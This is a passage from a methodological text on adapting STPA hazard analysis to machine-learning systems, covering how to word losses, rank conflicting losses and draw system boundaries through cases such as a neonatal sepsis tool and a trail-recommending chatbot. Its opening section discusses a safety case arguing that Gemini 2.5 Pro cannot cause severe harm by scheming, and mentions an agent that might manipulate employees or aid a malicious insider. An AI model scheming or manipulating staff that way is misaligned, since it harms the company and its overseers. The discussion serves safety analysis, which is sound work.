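The environment includes the internet, the regulators and Gemini as Google supplies it. RobotCorp's configuration of Gemini is part of the system, because the company can vouch for that configuration but not for the base model. The safety claim covers three months. If the company moves to a new version of Gemini, the agent may not add code to the products until the company has validated it again.

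When the team compared this description with British guidance on insider threats, it realised that it had not considered an agent that manipulates employees or helps a malicious person reach company data. The exercise shows that a small team can write a specific description in a few months, but because it was fictional and had no real evidence to draw on, it can't show whether the description would have prevented an accident.

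Analysing one use at a time is slow for a company with dozens of uses. It also tempts analysts to keep narrowing the scope until the safety argument works. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking whether a safety argument holds only because someone has narrowed the scope.

Analysts can save work by covering several uses in one analysis, but if they define the class of uses vaguely, readers may not know what the analysis covers. For example, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given setting, for deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro internally. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. An outside review led by Stephen Barrett, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found the safety case's scope unclear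 in several respects.

| Question | Google DeepMind's case, according to the reviewers | RobotCorp's description |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | Unclear whether it is the model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails | The configured model, its permissions and the controls around it |
| Where do people use it? | "Internal deployment", which could mean a few teams or all of Google | Product development at one company |
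| Which harms count? | "Severe harm", without a definition, and unclear whether mistakes or human misuse count | Injuries to workers, and financial losses of $10 million or more |
| How long does the claim hold? | No explanation of what behaviour would make it invalid | Three months, with a fresh check if the model changes |

Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search, so the second row matters a great deal. The reviewers had only limited contact with Google DeepMind, which may have had answers it did not publish. They could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model. Barrett also worked on the RobotCorp description, which helps explain why it answers the questions the review raised.

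A class of systems is more useful when its members share the features that affect safety. "Agents that propose code changes for a person to approve" specifies who acts on the output and what the agent may do. "Internal deployment" specifies neither, because it includes both an assistant that tidies meeting notes and an agent that can alter a product with a billion users.

**The developer's own processes.** Analysts can also treat the developer as the system and ask who chooses what the model optimises, who can stop a release, and what news of harm reaches those people. Kroll and colleagues use a definition of an AI system that would allow this, since it includes problem formulation, review and approval, and the incentives of the people involved. Analysts wouldn't need to list every use of the model, and they might have caught the cost label by asking who had approved it. But a hospital cannot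 use such an analysis to tell whether its own ward is safe, and outsiders may lack the access needed to carry it out. Kroll and colleagues base their argument on past disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and did not analyse an AI developer in this way.

What to analyse depends mostly on who is doing the analysis. A hospital or a robot maker knows its own setting and can analyse one use properly. A model developer can't foresee every setting, so it has more to gain from analysing its own processes and a few well-defined classes of use.

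In the railway and car industries, a component supplier states the conditions under which its safety claims hold, and the company that builds the component into a product must meet them. Barrett and colleagues want developers of frontier models to do the same, and report that none currently provides such a safety case to its customers. RobotCorp could not simply adopt Google DeepMind's safety case, partly because that case relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get when buying the model.

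## Turning what stakeholders value into a list of losses

Once the analysts know who the stakeholders are and how people will use the system, they can write the losses. Leveson and Thomas give a simple method. The analyst puts "loss of" in front of each value or goal, so "transportation" becomes "loss of transportation". This works for lives, aircraft and electricity, because everyone knows what it means to lose them. It works less well for many values people mention when discussing ML systems. "Loss of efficiency" could mean that a nurse wastes ten minutes on a false alarm or that a hospital misses a savings target, and those would lead to different analyses. It is safer to state who loses what in a short sentence.

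The analysts also have to decide how bad an outcome must be before they list it as a loss. Nurses value quiet shifts, but most would accept some false alarms if the sepsis tool caught more infections early. They would probably stop accepting them if the alarms took so much time that other babies had to wait for care, so the analysts should list that delay in care as the loss.

### Rules for wording a loss

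Leveson and Thomas give four tips for listing losses. The list can include any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. The losses should not mention individual components or causes. They can involve things the designers do not directly control. Analysts should also record their assumptions and anything they exclude.

The table applies these tips to the sepsis tool and adds some other common mistakes. The entries are illustrative.

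| Mistake | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a component | The heart monitor sends bad data | A baby dies or suffers lasting harm |
| Blaming a person | A nurse ignores a warning | A baby dies or suffers lasting harm |
| Describing the software | The algorithm is opaque | Parents cannot challenge a wrong decision about their child |
| Negating a vague value | Loss of efficiency | False alarms take so much time that other babies wait for care |
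| Naming a missing solution | Nobody audits access to the records | Strangers learn private details of a baby's health |
| Listing only what the designers control | No entry for the rest of the hospital | Patients on other wards wait too long for urgent test results |
| Dropping a loss without comment | No entry for makers of rival tools | "Excluded: rivals' lost sales, because the team accepts ordinary competition" |

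The monitor and the nurse lead to the same loss, which is one reason a list of losses can be much shorter than a list of things that might go wrong. Listing either one would also narrow the search for causes. A team that lists "the heart monitor sends bad data" would look for faults in the monitor and might not consider a clinician who misreads a good signal. The poor entries can still be useful later in the analysis. De Troya and colleagues, for example, treat the opacity of a decision-making algorithm as a hazard.

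Because any stakeholder's loss can count, a list of losses may include some unusual entries. Leveson reproduces a list of seven losses for a spacecraft meant to explore an outer planet's icy moon. One is that microbes from Earth kill or mutate any organisms on the moon. Another is that a later mission finds microbes from Earth and mistakes them for native life. A third is that an incident on this mission, such as damage to the launch pad, makes a different mission fail. The engineers wrote a rationale beside each of these three because readers might otherwise wonder why it was included.

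Even this list includes a loss, the harm to native organisms, that isn't linked to any hazard. Contamination of the moon is linked to the later mission's mistake but not to this loss. This is probably an oversight, and the team could have caught it by checking that every loss had at least one hazard.

### PHASE and its three kinds of loss

Most of the handbook's examples come from aircraft, spacecraft and power stations, so an ML team that copied them could easily overlook privacy or discrimination. PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) is meant to help prevent this. Rismani and colleagues first posted it in 2024 and have revised it since. To develop it, they asked ML practitioners how they managed ethical and social risks, then compared FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models and applied STPA to two medical systems. They turned what they learned into a guideline and tested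 it with graduate students and in workshops.

PHASE sorts losses into three categories. Safety-critical losses are the traditional kind, and cover death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses arise when the system does not perform as people expect, and include lost time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses are harms to people and groups that fit neither of the other categories, such as loss of privacy, justice or a sense of identity.

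The three case studies produced these losses:

| Case | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for premature babies | Death or injury of a baby | Time; the physician's credibility | Patient privacy |
| Automated insulin dosing | Death or injury of the patient | Efficiency; money | Quality of life, meaning comfort and autonomy |
| Storyboarding with a text-to-image model | None | Efficiency; quality; reputation | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

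In storyboarding, a filmmaker uses generated pictures to show a client how a video might look. This use has no safety-critical losses, so an analyst who thought of safety only as preventing injury would have had nothing to analyse. The detailed write-up of the sepsis case adds a fifth loss, "loss of quality", which covers both the care and the technology.

The lists depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. For storyboarding, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, including artists who use the models. For insulin dosing, the lead author worked with two researchers in reinforcement learning, a kind of ML in which software learns by trial and error. For the sepsis tool, the main sources were a published paper and conversations with two people building it. The researchers do not report interviewing patients or parents for either medical case.

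In the insulin case, the analysts noted that the patient's main caregiver is often worried and wants to protect their own mental health, and that the physician wants to maximise income. The final list has only "loss of quality of life" and "loss of money", with no stakeholder named for either. A reader can't tell whether these entries cover the caregiver and the physician or whether the analysts decided to leave them out, so a later team could drop the caregiver without noticing.

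### Using a taxonomy to fill the gaps

The storyboarding case has a more serious gap. Rismani and colleagues mention sexual images made without the subject's consent among the known problems their analysis found. One of their hazards is that the system generates an unsafe image, such as one with adult content, which they trace to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. If the image shows a real woman, none of these losses describes the harm to her. The researchers drew the losses from values that artists and developers mentioned, and she might be neither. They were also following ordinary STPA at that point, without adapting it to look for social risks.

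PHASE now advises analysts to check their list against a taxonomy of harms. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) groups the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five types. Rismani also worked on PHASE. The taxonomy lists non-consensual sexual imagery under technology-facilitated violence, so an analyst who read it carefully would probably have added an entry for the woman in the picture.

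Analysts can go through the types one by one, ask whether any stakeholder could suffer that kind of harm, and write each harm they identify as a loss. The last column below is an attempt at this for the sepsis tool.

| Type of harm | What it covers | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing social groups | Probably none |
| Allocative | Lost opportunities or money | Families in some groups pay for longer hospital stays |
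| Quality-of-service | Alienation, extra effort or lost benefits when a system works worse for some groups | Babies in some groups miss out on earlier treatment |
| Interpersonal | Loss of control, violence, worse health, loss of privacy | Strangers learn private details of a baby's health |
| Societal | Damage to information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | New staff never learn to recognise sepsis unaided |

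A team should talk with stakeholders before using the taxonomy, because the taxonomy has gaps. Shelby and colleagues drew mainly on academic work, which they say reflects mostly Eurocentric views and leaves out important advocacy by communities. They also warn that a taxonomy can divert attention from harms it does not include. For example, the "increased labor" category covers the extra effort that some social groups must make to get a product to work for them, not the extra work of laboratory staff who receive too many urgent samples. A team might therefore overlook the laboratory unless someone talked to its staff.

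### Is low accuracy a loss?

PHASE describes performance-related losses as losses that emerge when a system misses targets for measures such as accuracy or recall (the share of real cases that a model finds). Rismani and colleagues give examples such as credibility, public trust and venture capital. They do not list "low accuracy" as a loss, although the definition could lead a team to do so. In the sepsis case, they treat a model that misses its performance requirements as a hazard, which can lead to loss of life, time, credibility and quality.

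One way to test an entry in the list is to imagine that it happens and nothing else follows, then ask whether a stakeholder has still lost something they value. When Rismani and colleagues wrote up the sepsis case, the tool was running in "shadow mode", with no clinician using it for diagnosis, so a drop in its accuracy would not have harmed a baby. Losses can occur even when accuracy is high. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that AI systems may operate exactly as their developers trained them and still lead to hazards.

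The wording of a loss affects what the team does next. If "low accuracy" is on the list, the developers can reach their accuracy target and report that they have prevented the loss. If the entry is "a baby dies or suffers lasting harm", they also have to ask what clinicians do when the model is wrong.

Some people pay for accuracy, such as the customers of a forecasting company. Leveson and Thomas would probably accept a loss of accuracy there as a loss of mission, which is among their examples. But it helps to ask why the customers need the forecasts, because otherwise the loss and the hazard can become almost identical. On the spacecraft list, one loss is that the mission's scientific data is not collected, and the matching hazard is that the mission is unable to collect data. That may be acceptable for a probe whose whole purpose is to collect data. In the sepsis case, "loss of quality"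 is nearly as close to "does not meet performance requirements", and the analysts learn little from it about who would suffer.

The performance category is also awkward because it is defined by how a loss comes about, while the safety-critical category is defined by what someone loses. A baby's death after a missed warning could belong in either. The overlap matters little if analysts use the categories to jog their memory, and arguing over where an entry belongs would waste a team's time.

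### An adaptation that keeps the first step as it is

Some adaptations of STPA to machine learning don't change how analysts choose losses. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt it to systems that use reinforcement learning, and state that the first step "remains unchanged". They focus on the later steps. An analyst can't easily list the individual commands of a neural network that goes straight from sensor readings to actions, so they divide the system's task into phases, test each phase under conditions such as strong wind or noisy sensors, and use the problems they find to improve the training.

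One example is a simulated drone that uses reinforcement learning to deliver a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop the package within half a metre of the target. Its four losses are death or injury of a person, property damage, damage to or destruction of the drone, and loss of the mission objective. The insulin system in PHASE also uses reinforcement learning and has four losses, but one of them is loss of the patient's quality of life.

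The two methods address different difficulties, and a team could use both. PHASE mostly adds reminders to the first step, since Leveson and Thomas already count lost reputation and leaked information as losses. The reminders are probably still worth having, because people tend to copy the examples in front of them. The drone list has no entry for disturbed wildlife or for walkers who came to the forest for quiet. "Environmental loss" is one of the handbook's own examples, though, so the unchanged first step could have prompted an entry for wildlife. The omissions are easy to understand in a demonstration that is mainly about testing.

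### Short lists and long lists

PHASE recommends four to six losses and no more than ten. Leveson and Thomas set no firm limit, but suggest that a team with more than about seven to ten hazards consider combining some. Leveson explains that people usually start with too many hazards because they mix in causes and finer details, and that the resulting analysis is often disorganised and incomplete. The same is probably true of losses.

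A much longer list is possible if a language model writes most of it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They chose it because it looked harmless. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and worked in stages:

1. The model suggested stakeholders from a description of the app, with prompts that encouraged it to include indirect ones. The resulting list had 20.
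2. For each stakeholder, the model suggested values and the matching losses. There were 145 losses, or about seven per stakeholder.
3. For each loss, the model suggested hazards. There were 1,159, or about eight per loss.
4. The model merged similar hazards while a person supervised how broad each one should be. This left 50.

Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers found hazards they say they would not otherwise have anticipated, including one about trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

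Many of the published losses are just values restated as negatives. "Accuracy of information" becomes "inaccuracy of information", and "personalization" becomes "lack of personalization". Few hikers would call a lack of personalisation unacceptable. Wrong information could kill a hiker or only waste an afternoon, yet both outcomes fall under the same entry. The hazards have similar problems. One listed hazard is that the system lacks a "centralized dashboard", which presupposes a particular solution.

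The researchers then chose to work on three of the 50 hazards, which were poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They did not choose the hazard that includes recommending trails in dangerous conditions, although it could lead to someone's death. They were illustrating a method, so their choice may not reflect what they think matters most. But it shows that a team with a long list of hazards still has to do most of the work of choosing between them. The researchers also report that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and that without technical support it could feel like bureaucratic paperwork.

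A current model would probably write better entries for less money, but someone would still have to read all 145 and decide which ones the stakeholders could not accept. A list of six is easy to read aloud in a meeting, and people can argue about each entry. However, the list may be short because the team asked only a few people, as the storyboarding case suggests.

A team can get some of the benefits of both a long list and a short one by writing the long list first and then grouping its entries. For the trail app, wrong maps, outdated closures and missing weather warnings could all go under "a hiker dies or suffers an injury". The team should keep the original entries beneath each group, with the name of the stakeholder who raised them, and give a reason for each entry it drops, so that someone can check later whether the grouping left out the concerns of a local business or a park ranger.

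### Ranking losses and dealing with conflicts

Leveson suggests ranking losses by level of severity, and gives the example of a robot meant to inspect and waterproof the heat-resistant tiles on the Space Shuttle.

| Level | Losses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of the shuttle and its crew; death or serious injury in the building where the robot works |
| 2 | Injury with long-term effects; damage that delays a launch or costs more than a set amount |
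| 3 | Minor injury; cheaper damage that delays nothing; damage to the robot |

Leveson gives an example safety policy alongside the list. Engineers must eliminate or mitigate every hazard that could injure people or damage the shuttle, but they need only make a reasonable effort to do so for hazards that could at worst damage the robot or objects in the work area. The list also includes an assumption that there is another way to service the tiles if the robot breaks down. Without that backup, damage to the robot could delay a launch and would presumably belong in level 2.

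Ranking is harder when preventing one loss makes another more likely. Rismani and colleagues describe this problem with the filters that block harmful prompts and images in text-to-image systems. A stricter filter lets fewer harmful images through, but it can also reject legitimate work, including prompts that are common in marginalised communities, so artists lose creativity and accessibility.

The analysts should start by keeping both losses on the list, in words that the people affected would recognise. "Poor balance between creativity and safety" is not a useful entry, because it doesn't describe a loss to anyone in particular. The artists' loss can go on the list even if the company's lawyers don't agree with it.

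Next, the analysts should check whether the losses conflict under any design or only under the one proposed. In Leveson's example of automatic train doors, the doors should stay closed between stations, but passengers must be able to escape a fire. The designers can meet both needs by letting the doors open in an emergency once the train has stopped, even if it isn't at a platform. Similarly, a better filter could reduce both kinds of error, although it is unlikely to eliminate either.

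Sometimes ranking the losses does not help. If the sepsis tool gives warnings more readily, it will miss fewer infections, but more healthy babies may receive antibiotics, which have side effects. Rismani and colleagues trace both late diagnosis and needless antibiotics to the same loss, harm to the baby, so ranking that loss first does not help the team set the warning threshold. The team needs to estimate how many babies each setting would harm, and how badly.

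If a conflict remains, someone has to decide which loss to accept more risk of. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that decisions about how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals "go beyond engineering". It cites Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who called such questions "trans-scientific" because they involve moral judgements. For the image filter, the analysts can estimate how much legitimate work each threshold would block and how many harmful images it would let through. A named person with the authority to decide should then choose the threshold, after hearing from both the artists and people who might appear in the images.

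## Drawing the system boundary, and why losses can fall outside it

After listing the losses, the analysts have to decide where to look for their causes. Almost anything can contribute to a loss, including the weather, and no team can redesign all of it. Leveson and Thomas therefore recommend drawing the system boundary around the parts that the system's designers have some control over. Their checklist for hazards extends this to whatever the operators can manage.

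The system boundary depends on the system's purpose, so it may not follow a physical edge such as a fence or a casing. To an airline, an airport is a place to load and unload passengers and cargo, so the system includes check-in counters, ramps and taxiways. To the businesses in the terminal, the airport is a place to sell things, so the parts that matter are shops and customers. Two analysts who have not agreed on the airport's purpose could draw different boundaries without noticing.

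The word "some" in the criterion matters because a team that asks only what it manages today will tend to leave out things it could change if it had to, such as the supplier's data, the staff training and the screen on which a nurse reads the warning. Leveson complains that engineers often draw convenient boundaries around the technical components and then produce automation that makes human error more likely.

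### A release, the wind and a city

Leveson and Thomas explain the criterion with a nuclear power plant. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material, a city lies nearby, and the wind blows towards it. The engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control the release. The table simplifies the example to two wind directions, with the city in a fixed place.

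| Plant | Wind | Deaths in the city? |
|---|---|---|
| Releases radioactive material | Towards the city | Yes |
| Releases radioactive material | Away from the city | No |
| No release | Towards the city | No |
| No release | Away from the city | No |

Only the case in the first row ends in deaths. A different wind or a plant that contained its material would have prevented them. The engineers can change only the plant, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss.

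The handbook separates hazards from losses mainly because losses may involve parts of the environment that the designers and operators control only partly or not at all, and it makes little sense to ask people to eliminate a state they can't influence. If deaths in the city were the hazard, the constraint would be "nobody in the city may die", which the engineers could not guarantee. They can design for the constraint "the plant must not release radioactive material".

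In the second row, the plant is in a hazardous state and nobody in the city dies. Leveson calls this kind of event an incident. The engineers should take it as seriously as the case in the first row, because nothing they did made the outcome better.

An **outside loss** is a loss that happens in the environment, where the system's designers and operators have partial control or none. The deaths in the city are an example. The same release can also cause losses inside the boundary. Leveson and Thomas link it to four losses, including the loss of power generation, which happens at the plant.

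### The same idea in notation

At any moment, the system has a state *s* and the environment has a state *e*, each consisting of the properties that matter to the analysis. For the nuclear plant, *s* is whether the plant is releasing material, and *e* is the wind and the position of the city. Let *L(s, e)* be true when *s* and *e* together lead to a loss.

A hazard is a set of system states alone. Let *E* be all the environment states the analysts consider plausible, and let *N* be the states the system must normally be in to do its job. The hazardous states *H* are then:

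*H* = { *s* : *s* is not in *N*, and *L(s, e)* is true for at least one *e* in *E* }

The members of *H* are all system states, and a state belongs to *H* if it leads to a loss in at least one environment *e*. In an outside loss, the people or things harmed are part of *e*. The residents of the city are part of the environment, so a list of system states can include the release that leads to their deaths but not the deaths themselves.

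Without the condition about *N*, the definition would include too much. "Aircraft in flight" would belong to *H*, since some *e*, such as a violent storm, turns it into a loss, and the matching constraint would be that aircraft must not fly. An ML team needs the same condition. Any hiker may trip on a trail that an app recommends, so without the condition, recommending any trail would belong to *H*, and the matching constraint would make the app useless.

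But analysts can abuse the condition. A company might argue that its image generator has to produce realistic pictures of real people to serve its purpose, and use the condition to remove that state from the list. A reviewer should compare any claim like this with the purpose stated in the description of the intended system.

Deciding what to include in *E* also takes judgement. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, recommends listing operating and environmental conditions during the first step. Leveson and Thomas consider these conditions mainly when they look for unsafe control actions. Berger recommends listing them earlier because the list helps to set the boundary and makes analysts less likely to miss dangers that arise only in certain combinations of conditions.

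The guide's example shows how much can depend on that list. A driverless machine, weighing about 30 tonnes with its load, carries goods outdoors around an industrial site in Nordic conditions. To keep the example short, Berger assumes daylight and a single machine, ignores the effect of the weather, and leaves the machine's safety functions out of the analysis.

According to its description, the machine has a stopping distance of about 15 metres at full speed on dry asphalt, and its safety sensors detect a person at 4 metres at most. The description also includes the assumption that the machine can stop within the distance it observes. The machine also has lidar and radar, which may have a longer range. But ice would lengthen the stopping distance, and an analysis with no ice in *E* would not show whether the machine could stop in time.

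Berger acknowledges these simplifications and warns that isolating a case from its surroundings can make the analysis invalid. According to the guide, teams should make such decisions deliberately, with advice from people who know the system. They should record the decisions and revise them if the case turns out to lack something important.

### The trail app and the nesting birds

The trail app's boundary is harder to draw than a power plant's because the app has no fence and does nothing physical. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* lists as one hazard that the system "recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This would be better as two entries, since recommending trails in sensitive areas leads mainly to damaged habitat, while recommending them during hazardous conditions leads mainly to injured hikers.

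The app consists of a language model that follows the developers' written instructions and fetches information from a trail database. The developers control the instructions and can check an answer before the user sees it, so the recommendation is inside the system boundary. The damaged habitat is outside it because the developers don't control the hikers or where birds nest. The database is a borderline case because another company runs it, but the developers could probably add a second source, such as a map of protected areas.

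Suppose the app recommends a path through sand dunes, and 200 hikers a month follow the recommendation. In the nesting season, one nest fails for every 50 hikers who pass. The park's ecologists would accept losing at most two nests a month. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Month | What the app does | Hikers it sends | Nests near the path | Nests that fail | Loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
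| October | Recommends the path | 200 | 0 | 0 | No |
| May | Recommends the path | 200 | 30 | 4 | Yes |
| May | Does not recommend it | 0 | 30 | 0 | No |

The app is in the same state in October as in the first row for May, and only the environment differs. Recommending the path is a hazard all year round because *L*(recommends, May) is true, even though *L*(recommends, October) is false. A team that tried the app only in the autumn would see no damage and might remove the hazard from its list.

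The team could also write a narrower hazard: "The app recommends a path through a nesting site during the nesting season." Leveson allows this, because a hazard can describe the system's relationship to something in its environment, such as an aircraft's distance from a mountain. The app could then still recommend the path to hikers in October. But it would need the dates of the nesting season, which might start early in a warm year. The broader wording needs only a reliable map. If the team chooses the narrower one, it should record the dates as an assumption.

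*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* says its approach goes beyond the traditional boundaries of STPA, and criticises predefined boundaries for limiting the risks and solutions that analysts consider. The point about risks is not convincing. The paper's example of a hazard beyond the traditional boundary is that the app does not support customisation, but customisation is well within the developers' control. The loss it leads to, a lack of personalisation, is unusual, though. The ecological hazard also fits ordinary STPA, which already accepts environmental losses.

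The criticism is stronger when applied to solutions. A park authority could fence off the dunes in May, but a team that looks only at what the app's developers control is unlikely to propose this. That may or may not be a good enough reason to move the boundary.

### How PHASE draws boundaries

In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues give analysts three criteria for choosing a boundary:

- which parts of the system its designers have some control over
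- how much information the analyst has about each part
- what goal regulations or policies set for the analysis

For example, a company repairing a roof can put up fences to stop workers falling from that roof, but not from the roof next door.

The second criterion is practical, since nobody can analyse a process they know nothing about, but it can exclude stages that the developer controls. In the text-to-image case, the researchers chose the stages for which they had the most public information. Their boundary for data processing begins after a team has identified its source datasets, so it excludes how the data was obtained. Artists who object to developers training models on their work are objecting to something that happened before that point. A company can decide what data it collects, so the control criterion alone would put its data collection inside the boundary. Analysts who exclude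 a stage for lack of information should give that reason, so that someone with better access could extend the boundary.

The third criterion can widen or narrow the system boundary. A regulation might require a hospital to examine a stage it would rather skip, or a company might examine only the stages that a regulation mentions.

Rismani and colleagues draw their boundaries around the processes of developing and using a system rather than around the model. Developers choose the data, labels, model type and measures of success, but they don't directly choose what the model learns. People in the case studies reported that they could see little of a model's internal representations and had little control over them. A boundary around the model alone would therefore leave out most of the decisions that people could change.

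PHASE does not prescribe how many boundaries to draw, but each of its case studies has three. For the sepsis tool, they cover preparing the training data, developing and evaluating the model, and using it on the ward.

Splitting the work like this makes each stage part of the environment for the others. In the insulin case, one design-stage hazard is that the model gives too large a dose in a simulation, and the analysts trace this to loss of life. A simulation contains no patients, so the worst-case *e* must be that somebody later installs the model in an artificial pancreas without catching the error. Similarly, mislabelled training data can harm a baby only if developers train a model on it and a ward relies on that model. For the people who prepare the data, the baby's death is an outside loss, although it would be an inside loss in an analysis of the whole hospital.

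Rismani and colleagues reply that the boundaries stay connected through shared control actions and feedback, so analysts can trace a hazard from one stage to a loss in another. This is true in principle, but someone has to do the tracing. Their own loss scenarios include missing feedback between the people who create a dataset and the developers who later train a model on it.

The insulin and text-to-image cases differ most at the stage where people use the system.

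| | Insulin dosing | Storyboarding with a text-to-image model |
|---|---|---|
| Development boundaries | Designing and training the model in simulation | Processing the training data; combining the model with filters in a public demo |
| Boundaries in use | The algorithm running in an artificial pancreas; doctors and family managing the patient's care | A filmmaker using the demo to make a video for a client |
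| Who or what has control in use | The learning algorithm sets the dose and its timing | The filmmaker writes prompts and chooses what to show |
| Example of a hazard in use | The patient gets a larger dose than needed | The video spreads false and harmful information |

In the artificial pancreas, an algorithm takes over control from people. In PHASE, automated agents can exercise control, so the analysts could draw a boundary around the running device and examine wrong doses directly. The patient is inside this boundary, so an injury from an overdose is a loss inside the system. But the algorithm can't be held accountable for a wrong dose, so the analysts still need the separate boundary around the people who designed it.

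Nobody directly controls what image the text-to-image model produces from a prompt, and people can use the demo for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. So they drew the boundary around making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, the filmmaker can change the prompt, filters can block an image, and someone can decide not to publish.

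The diagram for this stage also includes the viewer of the video in the system, which is doubtful under the control criterion. A filmmaker can choose what to show but has little control over how a stranger interprets it. The viewer therefore fits better in the environment, and a viewer who believes something false has suffered a loss outside the system.

### What changes when the line moves

Leveson calls the choice of boundary arbitrary because the person defining the system can draw it anywhere. The control criterion is only the most useful rule for choosing a boundary, and where it places the boundary depends on whose control the analyst considers.

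In one of Leveson's examples, a company builds a chemical plant far from any town, but over the years people move close enough for a chemical release to reach their houses. For the plant's designers, the release is the hazard and the houses are an environmental condition. If the analysis also covers the local government, houses within reach of a release become a hazard, because zoning laws could have kept them from being built there. The wind that carries a release is part of the environment in both analyses.

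The first two rows of this table come from Leveson's examples, and the other two apply the same reasoning to ML systems.

| Event or condition | Environmental condition for | Hazard for |
|---|---|---|
| People live within reach of a toxic release | The plant's designers | A local government that controls land use |
| Pilots are not attentive enough to avoid a nearby aircraft | The designers of a collision avoidance device | An air transport system that selects and trains pilots |
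| Blood test results take two days | The developers of the sepsis tool | A hospital that runs the laboratory |
| Hikers walk through the dunes in May | The developers of the trail app | A park authority that can close the path |

Analysts write a constraint for each hazard and look for ways in which people or machines could violate it, but they may only list an environmental condition as an assumption. If every team involved treats the slow laboratory as part of its environment, nobody will analyse why it is slow.

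Leveson holds designers responsible only for the factors they can control, including any safety requirements that the designers of a larger system pass down to them. A team could use this as an excuse to draw a tight boundary and disclaim responsibility for everything outside it. But the plant's designers still have a duty to give the authorities the information they need to plan for an emergency. By the same reasoning, the developers of the sepsis tool should tell the hospital how quickly they assumed test results would arrive.

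Boundaries can also overlap. Both a plant's designers and its regulator deal with design features that could cause a release, although the regulator may only approve and inspect. Overlap is useful as a second check, but it can be dangerous if nobody has settled who takes precedence. For example, keeping aircraft apart is inside the boundary of both ground control and TCAS, a cockpit device. In July 2002 they gave pilots conflicting advice over Überlingen, Germany, and two aircraft collided. Leveson counts the unresolved conflict between their responsibilities as one of the factors that contributed to the accident.

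### Common errors and how to spot them

Most mistakes with the boundary become visible when the analysts write the hazards. The examples below are illustrative.

| Error | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the loss as a hazard | "Birds abandon their nests" | The constraint asks designers to guarantee something they don't control |
| Writing an environmental condition as a hazard | "It is the nesting season" | The statement would be true even if the app did not exist |
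| Writing a cause as a hazard | "The trail database is out of date" | The entry names one part of the system |
| Listing a state the system needs | "The app recommends a trail" | The constraint would make the product useless |
| Using circular wording | "The app makes an unsafe recommendation" | Two reviewers with the same log could disagree about whether it happened |
| Drawing the boundary around the model | Every hazard concerns accuracy or data | Nobody who acts on the output is inside the system |
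| Stopping where the analyst's knowledge stops | "Data collection is out of scope" | The stated reason is access, not control |
| Choosing too mild a worst case | "Dry roads and daylight" | The system will also run in conditions the analysis leaves out |

Experienced analysts make some of these mistakes too. Leveson's lists for the robot that services Space Shuttle tiles include damage to the robot as both a loss and a hazard. Designers can't learn from the hazard entry which state to prevent. Another hazard on the list, "The robot base is unstable", is much more useful because it describes such a state.

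The text-to-image hazard about generating an "unsafe" image is worded circularly. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving out words like "unsafe" and "unintended" because the list of hazards is supposed to define "unsafe". "The system generates a sexual image of a real person without consent" would be easier to check.

Both medical cases in PHASE include a physician's misdiagnosis among the hazards. That wording covers only one kind of mistake by one person, whereas Leveson and Thomas want hazards worded to cover technical failures, design errors and human actions. "A baby with sepsis goes untreated" would cover a doctor who misreads the warning, a tool that never gives one and a laboratory that loses the sample.

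The diagram of the sepsis tool in use also leaves out nurses and parents. Rismani and colleagues say both groups would probably be involved, but they omitted them to keep the analysis simple. That may be acceptable in a first draft, but a nurse might well be the first person to see the warning, and the hospital has some control over what nurses do with it.

A reviewer can catch several of these errors by asking, for each hazard, who on the project could prevent it. If nobody could, the entry may be a loss or an environmental condition, or it may be a real hazard controlled by someone the analysts left outside the boundary.

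## When an outside loss justifies widening the analysis

A loss outside the system boundary does not by itself justify moving the boundary. If a constraint on the system is enough to prevent the loss, a wider analysis mostly adds work. Engineers at a nuclear power plant, for example, can protect a nearby city by containing the radioactive material.

A change inside the system can sometimes prevent an outside loss even when part of the cause is outside too. *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control* (Brazier, 2025) describes how the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England followed the overfilling of a petrol tank. Because a level switch was faulty, no alarm sounded and the pipeline did not shut down automatically. Vapour from the spilled petrol then reached an ignition source beyond the depot's boundary. The operators could not control sparks on neighbouring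 land, but stopping the flow when the tank was full would have prevented the explosion.

**Widening the analysis** means moving the boundary outwards, or adding a second analysis at a higher level, to cover more of what leads to a loss. It may be justified when the loss can still happen even if the system satisfies every constraint inside the boundary. Buncefield does not meet that condition, because the depot failed to enforce one of its own constraints.

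### Four questions about an outside loss

A team can decide what to do about an outside loss by answering four questions:

1. Is the loss unacceptable to a stakeholder?
2. Can the system still contribute to it when every constraint inside the boundary holds?
3. Does someone beyond the boundary control a missing factor?
4. Can the analysts inform or influence that party?

The word "contribute" is there because some losses would happen without the system. Hikers with guidebooks may trample nests in the dunes whatever a trail app recommends, and the app's developers don't need to widen their analysis to cover those hikers.

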